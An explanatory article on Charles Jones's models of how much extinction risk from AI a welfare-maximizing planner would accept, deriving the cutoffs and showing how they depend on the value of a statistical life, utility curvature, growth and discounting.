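# How the acceptable risk of extinction from AI depends on the value placed on being alive

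## Why the calculation needs a value for being alive

Some economists describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a gamble. AI could take over much of the work of invention and production and make people far richer than they are today, or it could kill everyone, perhaps because someone uses it to design a virus or because people lose control of a system more capable than they are. A planner deciding whether to go ahead needs to know the highest probability of extinction worth accepting for that wealth. That probability depends heavily on how good life already is. To put a figure on this, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), a measure from health and safety regulation that they estimate from what people give up to avoid small risks of dying.

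The calculation that later writers usually cite is by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who works on long-run growth. It began as back-of-the-envelope arithmetic that he did out of curiosity, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. He was surprised to find that people with one standard type of preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in exchange for a fifty-fold rise in consumption. Jones developed this into two small models in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and published the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

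In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) examines which assumptions determine whether humanity should stop building AI. Nobody knows the exact values of several inputs, and he does not try to settle the question. He has also cautioned that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. He assumes throughout that the good and bad outcomes probably go together, because a world in which AI is powerful enough to transform living standards is also the world in which it is most likely to be dangerous. He calls the resulting choice the Oppenheimer Question, after the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. The question is whether to develop AI that will raise economic growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, but has a small, one-time chance of killing everyone.

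People have started to use models like this in arguments about public spending. In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, drew on Jones's work to argue that societies spend far too little on preventing extinction, in a public lecture titled *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He relied mainly on Jones's follow-up paper, which uses the same value of life to calculate how much to spend on making AI safer. The baseline result is above 8% of GDP, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

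### Putting death, life and riches on one scale

Most economic choices don't require anyone to decide how good it is to be alive. A family choosing how much to save compares spending now with spending later, and it expects to be alive in both cases. If an economist adds the same constant to the family's wellbeing in every year, the best savings plan doesn't change.

The constant matters a great deal when extinction is a possible outcome. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares rules for slowing AI development without putting a value on life. In one calibrated scenario, a rule that puts safety research first leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, against 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the reduction in risk and the lost value separately, and deliberately does not convert one into the other. Anyone who wants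 to know whether such a trade is worth making, and at what point it would stop being worth making, has to supply that conversion.

Jones measures the value of being alive with flow utility, written u(c), which is the wellbeing a person gets from one year of life at consumption c. Death gets the value zero, as it does in the economist Philip Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL*. Jones notes that this choice is arbitrary. Setting death at minus six and lowering every other value by six would change no decision, because decisions depend only on the gaps between being dead, living as people do now, and living in great wealth. The size of the gap between death and present life is a substantive matter, though, and most of the argument depends on it.

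The function that Jones uses is a workhorse of macroeconomics with one addition:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

The curvature γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. At consumption level c, one more dollar adds c^(−γ) to wellbeing, so each time consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and an eighth as much when γ is 3. Economists also use γ to measure risk aversion, since people for whom extra money quickly loses its value have little reason to risk what they have to get more.

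The intercept ū ("u-bar") is added because the other term is negative whenever γ is above 1. Without a positive constant, every life, however comfortable, would then have a value below zero and count as worse than being dead.

When γ is above 1, the intercept ū is also a ceiling on the value of a year of life. This is easiest to see when γ = 2, because the formula simplifies to u(c) = ū − 1/c. The gap between the value of a year of life and ū is then 1/c. If today's consumption counts as 1, the gap is 1 today, 0.1 at ten times today's consumption, and 0.001 at a thousand times. The gap never reaches zero, so no amount of consumption lifts the value of a year of life above ū. Jones finds that a year of life is worth only ū even in what he calls a singularity, the limiting case in which AI makes consumption infinite.

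Logarithmic utility, the case of γ = 1, has no such ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units. A planner with this function, or with any γ below 1, would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that implication unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses γ above 1.

### What people pay to avoid small risks

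Nobody can observe ū, but economists can observe how people trade money against danger. They look at the extra pay people want for hazardous jobs, the safety features people buy for their cars, the smoke detectors they install, and their survey answers.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* illustrates the method with an example. Suppose a measure would lower the risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average, it would prevent one death. If people would pay an average of $100 each for the measure, together they would pay $100 × 100,000, or $10 million, to prevent one expected death. That total is the value of a statistical life.

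No one in the example has put a price on their own life or anyone else's. EPA warns against reading the VSL as what people would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and it has considered replacing the term with "value of mortality risk reduction" because the familiar name sounds like a price on a life. The warning also matters for Jones's use of the number, because the VSL comes from people's choices about risks of one in many thousands, while the gamble on AI may involve risks of several in a hundred.

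Still, $10 million is a common starting figure. US federal agencies generally use about that much when they set health, safety and environmental rules, according to Gilson (2026). Jones continues to use it in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which values avoiding a 1% risk of death at 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States.

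### From $10 million to a value of six

To get from the VSL to the utility function, Jones needs the value of a single year. The calibration takes three steps of arithmetic.

1. Start with a VSL of about $10 million, and apply it to somebody aged 40 who can expect to reach 80.
2. Spread it evenly over those years: $10,000,000 ÷ 40 = $250,000 for each year of life.
3. Divide by average US consumption per person, about $40,000 a year: $250,000 ÷ $40,000 = 6.25, which Jones rounds to 6.

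The result is v, the value of a year of life measured in years of current consumption. By this calculation, a typical American values a year of being alive at about six times their consumption that year.

A year of life can be worth more than everything a person consumes in it because the last dollar a person spends does much less good than the first. The first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter, and the last few hundred perhaps buy a better phone. The market value of a year's consumption counts every dollar at the low worth of the last one, but a person who is alive gets the full benefit of all of them, including the ones that matter most. Jones compares the difference to consumer surplus, the gap between what a purchase is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. If every dollar did the same amount of good, and wellbeing equalled consumption, v would be exactly 1.

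The link to the utility function is short enough to derive. Suppose a person faces a small probability p of losing a year of life that is worth u(c). The expected loss is p × u(c). Paying x dollars to remove the risk costs x × u′(c) in wellbeing, where u′(c) is the worth of one more dollar. The most the person would pay is the x that makes the two equal, so that x/p = u(c)/u′(c). This is the dollar value of a year of life, and dividing it by consumption gives Jones's definition:

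v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Putting in the utility function with γ above 1 turns this into v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1). Now measure consumption in units of today's average, so that c = 1. The power of c drops out, and what remains is v = ū − 1/(γ−1), or, the other way round:

ū = v + 1/(γ−1)

With v = 6 and γ = 2, the intercept ū is 6 + 1 = 7. With γ = 3, it is 6 + ½ = 6.5. In the logarithmic case, it is 6, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Jones gives the figure of 7, but the 6.5 and the other figures below are calculated from his formulas.

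Evidence about wages and smoke detectors bears on v. The intercept ū is then set so that the function agrees with v for a chosen γ, which is why Jones picks a new ū for each γ to keep v at 6. A critic who holds ū at 7 while moving γ from 2 to 3 unintentionally raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 6.5. To dispute the result, it therefore makes more sense to vary v than ū. The VSL alone cannot be used to estimate γ, which has to come from other evidence about how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

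### How much there is left to win

When today's consumption is set to 1, one more unit of consumption is worth one unit of wellbeing at the margin, so u(1) equals v. A typical life today has a wellbeing of 6, death has a wellbeing of 0, and γ changes only how far wellbeing can rise above 6.

| Consumption (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
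| 5 | 7.61 | 6.80 | 6.48 |
| 50 | 9.91 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 7.00 | 6.50 |

With γ = 2, a typical American already has about 86% of the wellbeing that unlimited consumption could provide, and with γ = 3, about 92%. Valued at what a dollar is worth to them today, moving from current living standards to unlimited consumption would add the equivalent of about $40,000 a year when γ is 2 and $20,000 when γ is 3. Being alive is worth $240,000 a year. A planner who gambles on AI therefore risks losing the value of being alive for the much smaller gain from extra consumption. Jones's example is that people in rich countries need more years to enjoy what they have, rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

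Life can improve on today's level by at most 1/(γ−1), which does not depend on v. A higher v therefore increases the loss from extinction without increasing the possible gain from AI. With γ = 2, if a year of life were worth 3 years of consumption, the ceiling would be 4 and people today would already be three quarters of the way there. If it were worth 12, the ceiling would be 13 and they would be twelve thirteenths of the way.

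Suppose, for simplicity, that consumption would stay at today's level forever without AI, and that AI would bring either unlimited consumption or extinction. For γ = 2, the choice is between a certain utility of 6 and a chance of 7, so the gamble stops being worthwhile once the risk of extinction passes one in seven. If v were 3, the limit would be one in four. Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 is lower than one in seven because it takes into account that consumption would grow even without AI. At ordinary growth of 2% a year, consumption doubles in about 35 years, which raises utility from 6 to 6.5, half the gain that unlimited consumption would bring.

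## Deriving the highest acceptable risk

Jones's cutoffs are lower than one in seven partly because of ordinary growth and partly because an AI that raises growth to 10% a year still takes decades to make people very rich. Adding these features one at a time leads to his published figures and shows how much each matters.

The rule for finding the cutoff stays the same throughout. Let U0 be total welfare without AI, and U_AI total welfare with AI if humanity survives. Adopting AI carries a one-time probability δ of killing everyone straight away, which leaves welfare at zero. A planner who maximizes expected welfare adopts AI as long as (1 − δ) × U_AI is greater than U0. The extinction cutoff, δ*, is the probability at which the two are equal:

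δ* = 1 − U0/U_AI

Jones calculates this cutoff for a few cases in the 2023 working paper. The figures below that he doesn't report are calculated from his equations, with a year of life worth v = 6 years of consumption unless otherwise stated.

### Today's consumption or unlimited consumption

In the simplest gamble, the one with the one-in-seven limit, every year has a wellbeing of v without AI and of ū with it, if people survive. Both futures contain the same years with the same weights, so the number of years cancels and only the ratio of the two levels is left:

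δ* = 1 − v/ū

The ceiling lies 1/(γ−1) above today's wellbeing. The cutoff is therefore 1/(γ−1) divided by v + 1/(γ−1), and multiplying the top and bottom by γ−1 gives a tidier form:

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ−1)v)

With γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 1/(1 + 6), or 14.3%. With γ = 3, it is 1/(1 + 12), or 7.7%. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts people's measured γ at around 1.5, which would give 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

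### Growth that would happen anyway

In Jones's baseline, consumption grows at g0 = 2% a year without AI. Wellbeing then differs from year to year, so the planner needs weights to add it up across years.

The weight on a year t years from now is proportional to e^(−rt), where r = ρ − b + m is the effective discount rate. Here ρ is the rate of time preference, at which the planner discounts later years, b is the birth rate, and m is the death rate. Births lower r because they add people whose wellbeing counts, and deaths raise it because they remove such people. Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so r is 2%, and a year 35 years away counts for about half as much as this one.

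Now take the case of γ = 2, where wellbeing is 7 − 1/c. People today fall short of the ceiling by 1. As consumption grows at 2% a year, the shortfall shrinks at 2% a year. For other values of γ above 1, the shortfall starts at 1/(γ−1) and shrinks at (γ−1)g0 a year. To find its average over the whole future, multiply each year's shortfall by that year's weight and add up. The weights r × e^(−rt) sum to one, so the average shortfall is its starting value times

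∫ r e^(−rt) e^(−(γ−1)g0 t) dt = r / (r + (γ−1)g0) = 1 / (1 + (γ−1)g0/r)

with the integral running from now to infinity. Call this the baseline-growth factor. With γ = 2, it is 1/(1 + 1), or a half. Average wellbeing without AI is thus 6.5 instead of 6, and the cutoff is 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%.

The welfare that unlimited consumption brings has not changed, so the cutoff falls in exact proportion to the average shortfall. The formula for the simplest gamble needs only to be multiplied by the factor:

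δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ−1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ−1)g0/r)

With γ = 3, the factor is 1/(1 + 2), or a third, so the cutoff falls from 7.7% to 2.6%. Jones reports the same two figures for a singularity with no change in mortality.

A higher γ therefore lowers the highest acceptable risk in two ways. It brings the upper limit on wellbeing closer to today's level, and ordinary growth then closes the remaining gap faster. In the simplest gamble, raising γ from 2 to 3 cuts the acceptable risk by a little under half. When the planner also accounts for ordinary growth, the same change cuts it by almost two thirds.

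A long record supports the assumption of 2% growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides, Jones (2025) notes that American growth stayed at about 2% through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. But he also suggests that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the latest to do so. If so, growth without AI would be below 2%. With g0 at 1%, the cutoffs for unlimited consumption rise to 9.5% for γ = 2 and 3.8% for γ = 3.

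### Growth of 10% a year

Few people expect consumption to become infinite. In Jones's other scenario, AI permanently raises growth to 10% a year. People with AI then also fall short of the ceiling, though by less over time. The same averaging applies, with g_AI in place of g0.

For γ = 2, the average shortfall with AI is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or one sixth, so average wellbeing is 6.83. Without AI it is still 6.5. The cutoff is 1 − 6.5/6.83, which is 4.9%. For γ = 3, average wellbeing is 6.45 with AI and 6.33 without it, and the cutoff is 1.9%. Both match Jones's table. Collecting the terms gives a single formula:

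δ* = (g_AI − g0) / { [1 + (γ−1)g0/r] × [r v + g_AI(1 + (γ−1)v)] }

For γ = 2, the numerator is 0.08 and the denominator is 2 × (0.12 + 0.70) = 1.64, which again gives 4.9%. As g_AI grows without limit, the formula approaches the one for unlimited consumption.

| Curvature γ | Today's consumption forever, or unlimited | 2% growth, or unlimited | 2% growth, or 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | any risk below 100% | any risk below 100% | 36.4% |
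| 1.01 | 94.3% | 93.4% | 35.0% |
| 1.5 | 25.0% | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity", because everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates. In the model, this is only roughly true. Growth of 10% delivers two thirds of the welfare gain from unlimited consumption with γ = 2, and nearly three quarters with γ = 3. Most of the shortfall comes from waiting, since consumption growing at 10% a year takes 23 years to rise tenfold. Faster growth closes the gap slowly. Even at 30% a year, the cutoff for γ = 2 is 6.3%, against 7.1% for infinite consumption.

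The formula also covers the more modest possibility in Jones's slides, that AI only keeps growth where it is. If growth would otherwise drop to 1% and AI holds it at 2%, the cutoff is 2.6% for γ = 2 and 1.3% for γ = 3. The γ = 2 cutoff is about half of what it is with 10% growth. A planner who expects stagnation without AI should therefore be willing to accept some risk even if AI would only maintain ordinary growth.

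### Why logarithmic utility gives such different answers

When γ = 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, so we calculate the average from today's wellbeing, v, instead. Growth at rate g adds g units of wellbeing every year, so a person has v + gt after t years. Under the planner's weights, the average year is 1/r years away, or 50 years when r is 2%. Average wellbeing is therefore v + g/r.

Without AI, that is 6 + 0.02/0.02, or 7. With growth of 10%, it is 6 + 0.10/0.02, or 11. The cutoff is 1 − 7/11, or 36%, and in symbols:

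δ* = (g_AI − g0) / (r v + g_AI)

Jones reports 35% because he computes this row at γ = 1.01 rather than exactly 1. Putting 1.01 into the general formula gives the same figure.

The result differs from the γ = 2 case because a person with logarithmic utility values the later growth more. Fifty years of 10% growth multiply consumption by about 148, which raises that person's wellbeing by 5 units, from 6 to 11. With γ = 2, the gain is less than 1 unit, however long the growth lasts.

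Because the gain has no upper limit, some finite growth rate can compensate for any risk of extinction short of certainty. A planner with logarithmic utility needs growth of 16% a year to accept a 50% risk, 128% to accept a 90% risk, and about 1,390% to accept a 99% risk. At that last rate, consumption would multiply roughly a million times every year. Unlimited consumption exceeds what any finite growth rate provides, so it would justify any of these risks. As g_AI grows, the terms g0 and r × v in the formula become negligible next to it, and the cutoff approaches 100%.

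If γ is 0.8 or less, 10% growth raises wellbeing at least as fast as the planner discounts it. Total welfare is then infinite even without a singularity, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get 10% growth.

Jones's 93.4% for a singularity at γ = 1.01 deserves some suspicion for a related reason. Utility does have a ceiling in this case, of 6 + 1/0.01, or 106. But a person would need 2^100 times today's consumption, a 31-digit multiple, to get halfway from today's 6 to that ceiling. Nobody has evidence about how much people would enjoy consumption that high. The 35% for 10% growth depends much less on consumption that high, because discounting gives little weight to the distant centuries.

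### Patience and the revised figures

When utility is bounded, a lower discount rate reduces the highest acceptable risk through the baseline-growth factor, even though a planner with a lower rate cares more about the future that AI would make rich. Ordinary growth will eventually take people close to the upper bound on utility, and AI only gets them there earlier. A patient planner gives most weight to the later years, when AI adds almost nothing to utility but extinction would still take away everything.

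Jones illustrates this by lowering ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which reduces r to 0.55%. With mortality unchanged, the singularity cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% for γ = 3. As r approaches zero, so does the cutoff. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) draws the same contrast using a different argument. Without discounting, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value, while any future that ends has finite value. A planner who discounts may prefer early growth even if extinction is certain to follow eventually.

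Raising the discount rate increases the acceptable risk only up to a point, because a planner with a very high rate hardly cares about riches that take decades to build up. For γ = 2 and growth of 10%, the cutoff peaks at about 5.7% when r is close to 5%. For γ = 3, the peak is about 3.0%, at an r of around 9%. Defending a 10% risk within this model, with these growth rates and no gain in life expectancy, therefore requires different assumptions about curvature or the value of life.

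Discounting may also explain why Jones has since given lower numbers. The 4.9% and 1.9% come from the November 2023 working paper. Jones issued another version in April 2024 and published the journal article later that year. According to Tom Houlden's 2024 summary for non-economists, Jones revised the model so that people can discount their own future at a different rate than the planner discounts later generations. In the October 2025 slides, which cite the journal article, Jones puts the cutoff at "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3.

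Of the two cutoffs, only 1.9% fits that description. In the 2023 formula, an effective discount rate of about 0.45% would lower the γ = 2 cutoff to 2%, so giving more weight to later generations could account for the whole difference. The slides also list 33% for logarithmic utility, which matches the one-in-three gamble in Jones's simpler model, where the planner chooses how long to run the AI. A lower discount rate would instead have raised the logarithmic cutoff, to 63% at r = 0.45%. Until both treatments of discounting give the same cutoff for γ = 2, 4.9% is best read as the cutoff for a discount rate of 2% only.

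### Why population size drops out

The formulas do not depend on the starting population, because it multiplies welfare both with and without AI and cancels when one is divided by the other. If twice as many people were alive, extinction would destroy twice as much welfare, but twice as many people would also enjoy the growth, so each person would face the same gamble.

Jones's planner adds up individual wellbeing and attaches no separate value to the survival of humanity. Jones points out that the planner therefore treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. He adds that many people instinctively disagree, and that following those instincts could lead to lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

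If population growth is the same with and without AI, it affects the cutoff through the effective discount rate. Faster growth lowers r because more of the people who count live in the future, and a lower r reduces the cutoff when AI offers unlimited consumption. If AI itself raises population growth, the cutoff can rise a great deal. harsimony let AI raise growth from 1% to 2% a year and found an acceptable risk of 52%. In that version of the model, acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth and passes 100% at high enough rates, which is impossible for a probability. When harsimony made welfare depend on the logarithm of the population, the figure fell to 36%, and with a still more cautious function it fell to 8%. How a planner values larger populations can therefore matter as much as how the planner values larger incomes.

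The one discrepancy between the two derivations is that harsimony's singularity formula has the ceiling ū where Jones has v. With γ = 2 and population growth unchanged, using ū = 7 instead of v = 6 would lower the cutoff from 7.1% to 6.25%.

### How strongly the value of life moves the cutoff

To measure the influence of v, economists would use an elasticity, the percentage change in the cutoff for a 1% change in v. With unlimited consumption, v appears only in the term 1/(1 + (γ−1)v), so the baseline-growth factor has no effect on the elasticity. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to log v gives:

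elasticity = −(γ−1)v / (1 + (γ−1)v)

At v = 6, the elasticity of the acceptable risk with respect to v is −6/7 (about −0.86) for γ = 2 and −12/13 (about −0.92) for γ = 3. If the true value of a year of life were 10% higher than Jones assumes, the acceptable risk would be about 8% lower. Doubling v would multiply the acceptable risk by 7/13 for γ = 2, a 46% reduction, and by 13/25 for γ = 3, a 48% reduction.

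The elasticity equals −v/ū, so its size is the share of the highest possible wellbeing that people already have. The closer people are to that maximum, the closer the cutoff comes to moving in inverse proportion to the value of life.

For 10% growth, the elasticities are slightly larger in magnitude, at −0.88 for γ = 2 and −0.93 for γ = 3. Under logarithmic utility, the response to v is weaker, at −0.55, because the gains from AI are large compared with the value of present life. With logarithmic utility and unlimited consumption, v has no effect, and the planner accepts any risk short of certainty whether a year of life is worth 3 or 300 years of consumption.

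For γ of 2 or 3, an error in the value of life changes the cutoff more than an error of the same proportion in the forecast of AI's benefits. Doubling AI-driven growth from 10% to 20% a year raises the γ = 2 cutoff by about a fifth, from 4.9% to 5.9%, and the γ = 3 cutoff from 1.9% to 2.2%. Doubling the value of a year of life cuts both cutoffs almost in half.

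## Choosing a plausible range for the value of a year of life

Jones gets his value of 6 by dividing a VSL of $10 million by 40 years of life and then by $40,000 of consumption. All three numbers are open to question. American regulators now use VSLs of around $14 million, while researchers who pool published studies tend to get $8 million or $9 million. Regulators often discount later years of life, which leaves fewer years to divide by. Jones has since raised his figure for American consumption per person to $56,000.

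### What American regulators use

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for 2025 in the current version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million, in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026).

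This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. DOT started from $9.1 million in 2012. HHS started from $9.0 million in 2013, the midpoint of the $4.2 million to $13.7 million range in a literature review. Both departments have since raised their figures by about 55% to keep up with prices and incomes, without adding new studies. HHS assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, but *A two-stage random-effects estimator for meta-analyses of the value per statistical life* (Newbold, Dockins and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker link in American studies. In its main estimates, a 1% rise in income changed the VSL by between −0.07% and 0.39%, with wide margins of error. If the true response is that weak, adjusting for income growth has made the official values too high.

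EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, compared with DOT's $12.5 million for 2022. EPA adjusts its central figure only for inflation. That figure is based on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, ranging from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. EPA acknowledges that these studies are old enough to reflect outdated preferences, and that most are wage studies that may contain considerable measurement error.

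EPA has also stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of air pollution rules. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, criticizes that decision in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. The dispute is about whether to use a VSL for those rules, so it doesn't provide a better estimate of the VSL.

### How wage studies and surveys reach their numbers

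In a wage study, researchers compare similar workers who face different risks of dying on the job. Suppose the riskier job adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Ten thousand such workers together receive an extra $10 million a year, and one of them is expected to die from the added risk, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. It is hard to isolate the pay for that risk, because dangerous jobs also cause more injuries, and the people who take them may mind danger less than others do. In a survey, researchers describe a small reduction in risk and ask people what they would pay for it. Surveys can include people who don't work and cover any kind of risk, but respondents don't actually have to pay, and some offer about as much for a small reduction as for a large one.

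Surveys have often produced lower values than wage studies. An earlier analysis that Newbold and colleagues review found that the mean VSL from wage studies was roughly three times the mean from surveys. The five survey estimates in the EPA's list range from $2.7 million to $8.5 million, all below the agency's central value.

Part of the gap comes from how researchers summarize survey answers. In one of their main comparisons, Newbold and colleagues got $8.4 million from studies of actual choices and $6.6 million from surveys. Some of the survey estimates were medians, which are lower than means because a few people offer very large sums. When they used only means, the survey figure rose to $8.0 million.

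### What the pooled studies show

The largest analysis so far is *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, published in 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries. It collected more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies and based its recommendations on the roughly 2,400 from 2009 or later.

The 38 American studies in that newer group gave a mean of $7.2 million, with a 95% confidence interval from $5.4 million to $8.9 million. The OECD chapter *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* adjusts for income and recommends $8.5 million for the United States, in 2022 dollars. Scaling the interval by the ratio of $8.5 million to $7.2 million gives a range of $6.4 million to $10.5 million. The recommended value is $8.4 million for the European Union and $2.7 million for the world, because average incomes are much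 lower worldwide.

Those intervals understate the uncertainty because they leave out the effect of choosing different data and methods. The OECD's 2012 recommendation for its member countries comes to $4.6 million in 2022 dollars after adjusting for income growth. Its new recommendation is $7.1 million, more than 50% higher.

Newbold and colleagues also reviewed earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Their low estimates averaged $5.2 million, their midpoints $7.4 million and their high estimates $9.5 million, in 2020 dollars. The economist Spencer Banzhaf had combined several of these in a "meta-analysis of meta-analyses", one version of which gave a mean of $7.6 million and a 90% interval from $2.0 million to $13.1 million. From their own 113 American estimates, Newbold and colleagues suggest a central value of about $8 million and a range of $6 million to $10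 million. They describe their results as a demonstration of a method rather than a definitive answer.

### Correcting for studies that nobody published

These averages may be too high if researchers and journals hold back low results. A wage study can easily find, by chance, that dangerous jobs pay less than safe ones. The researcher may decide that something went wrong and not publish the result. A study that errs by the same amount on the high side looks more believable and gets published.

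To detect this, statisticians compare each estimate with its margin of error. Imprecise estimates should scatter evenly above and below precise ones, so a shortage of low, imprecise estimates suggests that some are missing. A correction called trim-and-fill adds imaginary studies to restore the balance. It lowered two of the central estimates that Newbold and colleagues highlight to $6.1 million and $6.3 million. Their lowest corrected estimate from the combined wage and survey data was $4.8 million.

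Other researchers have made far larger cuts. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* cites one team that lowered the mean from wage studies by 70% to 80%, and another that lowered the mean from surveys by 90%. The second team's corrected values never exceeded $1 million, but its surveys came from around the world, so they don't give an American VSL.

The OECD made no correction, partly because it doubts the test. Survey researchers often use statistical methods that rule out negative answers, which can make low results scarce even if every result is published. It instead tried to limit the bias by including working papers, theses and negative estimates.

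The quality of the data on deaths also matters. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found relatively little publication bias in wage studies that used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, an official American count of deaths at work. After correcting a large set of wage estimates for this bias, he still got $8.8 million. A moderate correction therefore seems reasonable for the United States, but a cut of 70% or more would mean setting aside what looks like the best wage data.

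### How many years to divide by

Jones's choice of a 40-year-old is sensible because 40 is also the average age in the studies behind HHS's value, and Kearsley puts a 40-year-old's remaining life expectancy at 40.7 years.

EPA recommends against dividing a VSL by life expectancy to get the value of a year of life. Doing so assumes that every remaining year has the same value and that the VSL is the sum of those values, after any discounting. If that were true, older people would be willing to pay less to avoid a given risk, since they have fewer years to lose. Some studies find this, others find that the VSL peaks in middle age, and still others find no clear relationship or an increase with age.

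If the VSL were $10 million at every age, somebody with 20 years left would value each year at $500,000, or 8.9 years of consumption at $56,000 a year, while somebody with 60 years left would value each at $167,000, or 3.0 years of consumption. Regulators can avoid choosing between these values by applying one VSL to everyone, as the EPA does. Jones's model requires a choice because it measures wellbeing per year.

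The choice can matter a great deal in practice. *Two numbers, one decision*, from the British research organization the Office of Health Economics, describes a study of deaths from London's summer heat. The estimated value of the deaths was £987 million using the VSL and £453 million using the value of a life-year.

Discounting raises the value of each year. At 3% a year, HHS counts a 40-year-old's remaining life as 23.1 years, because later years count for less. A VSL of $10 million then gives $433,000 per year instead of the undiscounted $250,000. At 7%, the other rate HHS uses, the same remaining life counts as 13.7 years and each year is worth $730,000.

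Those are rates for discounting money, and they don't apply directly to Jones's model. One reason to discount future money is that people expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. For the same reason, they will then pay more for a year of life. HHS accounts for this by raising its values for future years by 1.117% a year. But when it divides the VSL by 23.1, it treats every remaining year as worth the same number of dollars. If the value of a life-year grows at 1.117% while the discount rate stays at 3%, 40 years count as about 28. With consumption of $56,000, v is then 6.4, compared with 7.7 under HHS's method.

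In his paper on spending to reduce AI risk, Jones discounts wellbeing instead of money, at 1% a year. At that rate, 40 years count as 32.8 and v is 5.4. Some discounting therefore fits his framework, but discounting at the full 3% with a constant dollar value per year overstates v.

### Which consumption figure to use

The $40,000 comes from Jones's 2023 working paper. In the spending paper, Jones uses $56,000, which he gives as American consumption per person in 2023. Combining each figure with the two ways of counting years produces four values of v from the same $10 million VSL:

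| How the 40 years count | Consumption of $56,000 | Consumption of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| Discounted at 3% (23.1 years) | 7.7 | 10.8 |

The highest value is 2.4 times the lowest, even though all the values use the same estimate of what people would pay to avoid a risk of death. Dividing by GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000, would lower the undiscounted value further, to 2.9. But GDP includes investment, which people do not consume in the same year, so it is the wrong measure for a model in which wellbeing depends on consumption.

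The VSL and consumption figures should describe the same people at the same time, so the more recent consumption figure is not necessarily the better one to pair with $10 million. In 2017, American consumption per person was about $40,000 and DOT's VSL was $10.2 million, which gives a v of 6.4. For 2023, consumption of $56,000 and DOT's VSL of $13.2 million give 5.9. Official values therefore still support a figure close to Jones's original 6. His v drops to 4.5 because he updated consumption but left the VSL at $10 million.

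A value near 4.5 has better support from the pooled studies. Their VSLs need to be in 2023 dollars to be comparable with 2023 consumption. US consumer prices rose by about 18% from 2020 to 2023, and by about 4% from 2022 to 2023. None of these sources gives v, so each value below is the VSL divided by the number of years and by $56,000.

| Source of the VSL | VSL in 2023 dollars | v, years equal | v, discounted at 1% | v, discounted at 3% |
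|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT | $13.2m | 5.9 | 7.2 | 10.2 |
| EPA | $11.1m | 5.0 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| Newbold and colleagues, central | $9.4m | 4.2 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| OECD, United States | $8.9m | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Newbold and colleagues, lower trim-and-fill figure | $7.1m | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

HHS's central value would give almost the same results as DOT's. HHS's low and high estimates, scaled to 2023 by the same factor as DOT's figure, give 2.7 and 8.8 when all years count equally.

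### The calibration in Jones's spending paper

In the spending paper, Jones divides $10 million by $56,000 and finds that an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. He does not report a value of v, but spreading that amount over 40 years gives 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life, a quarter less than the 6 he used to calculate the extinction cutoff.

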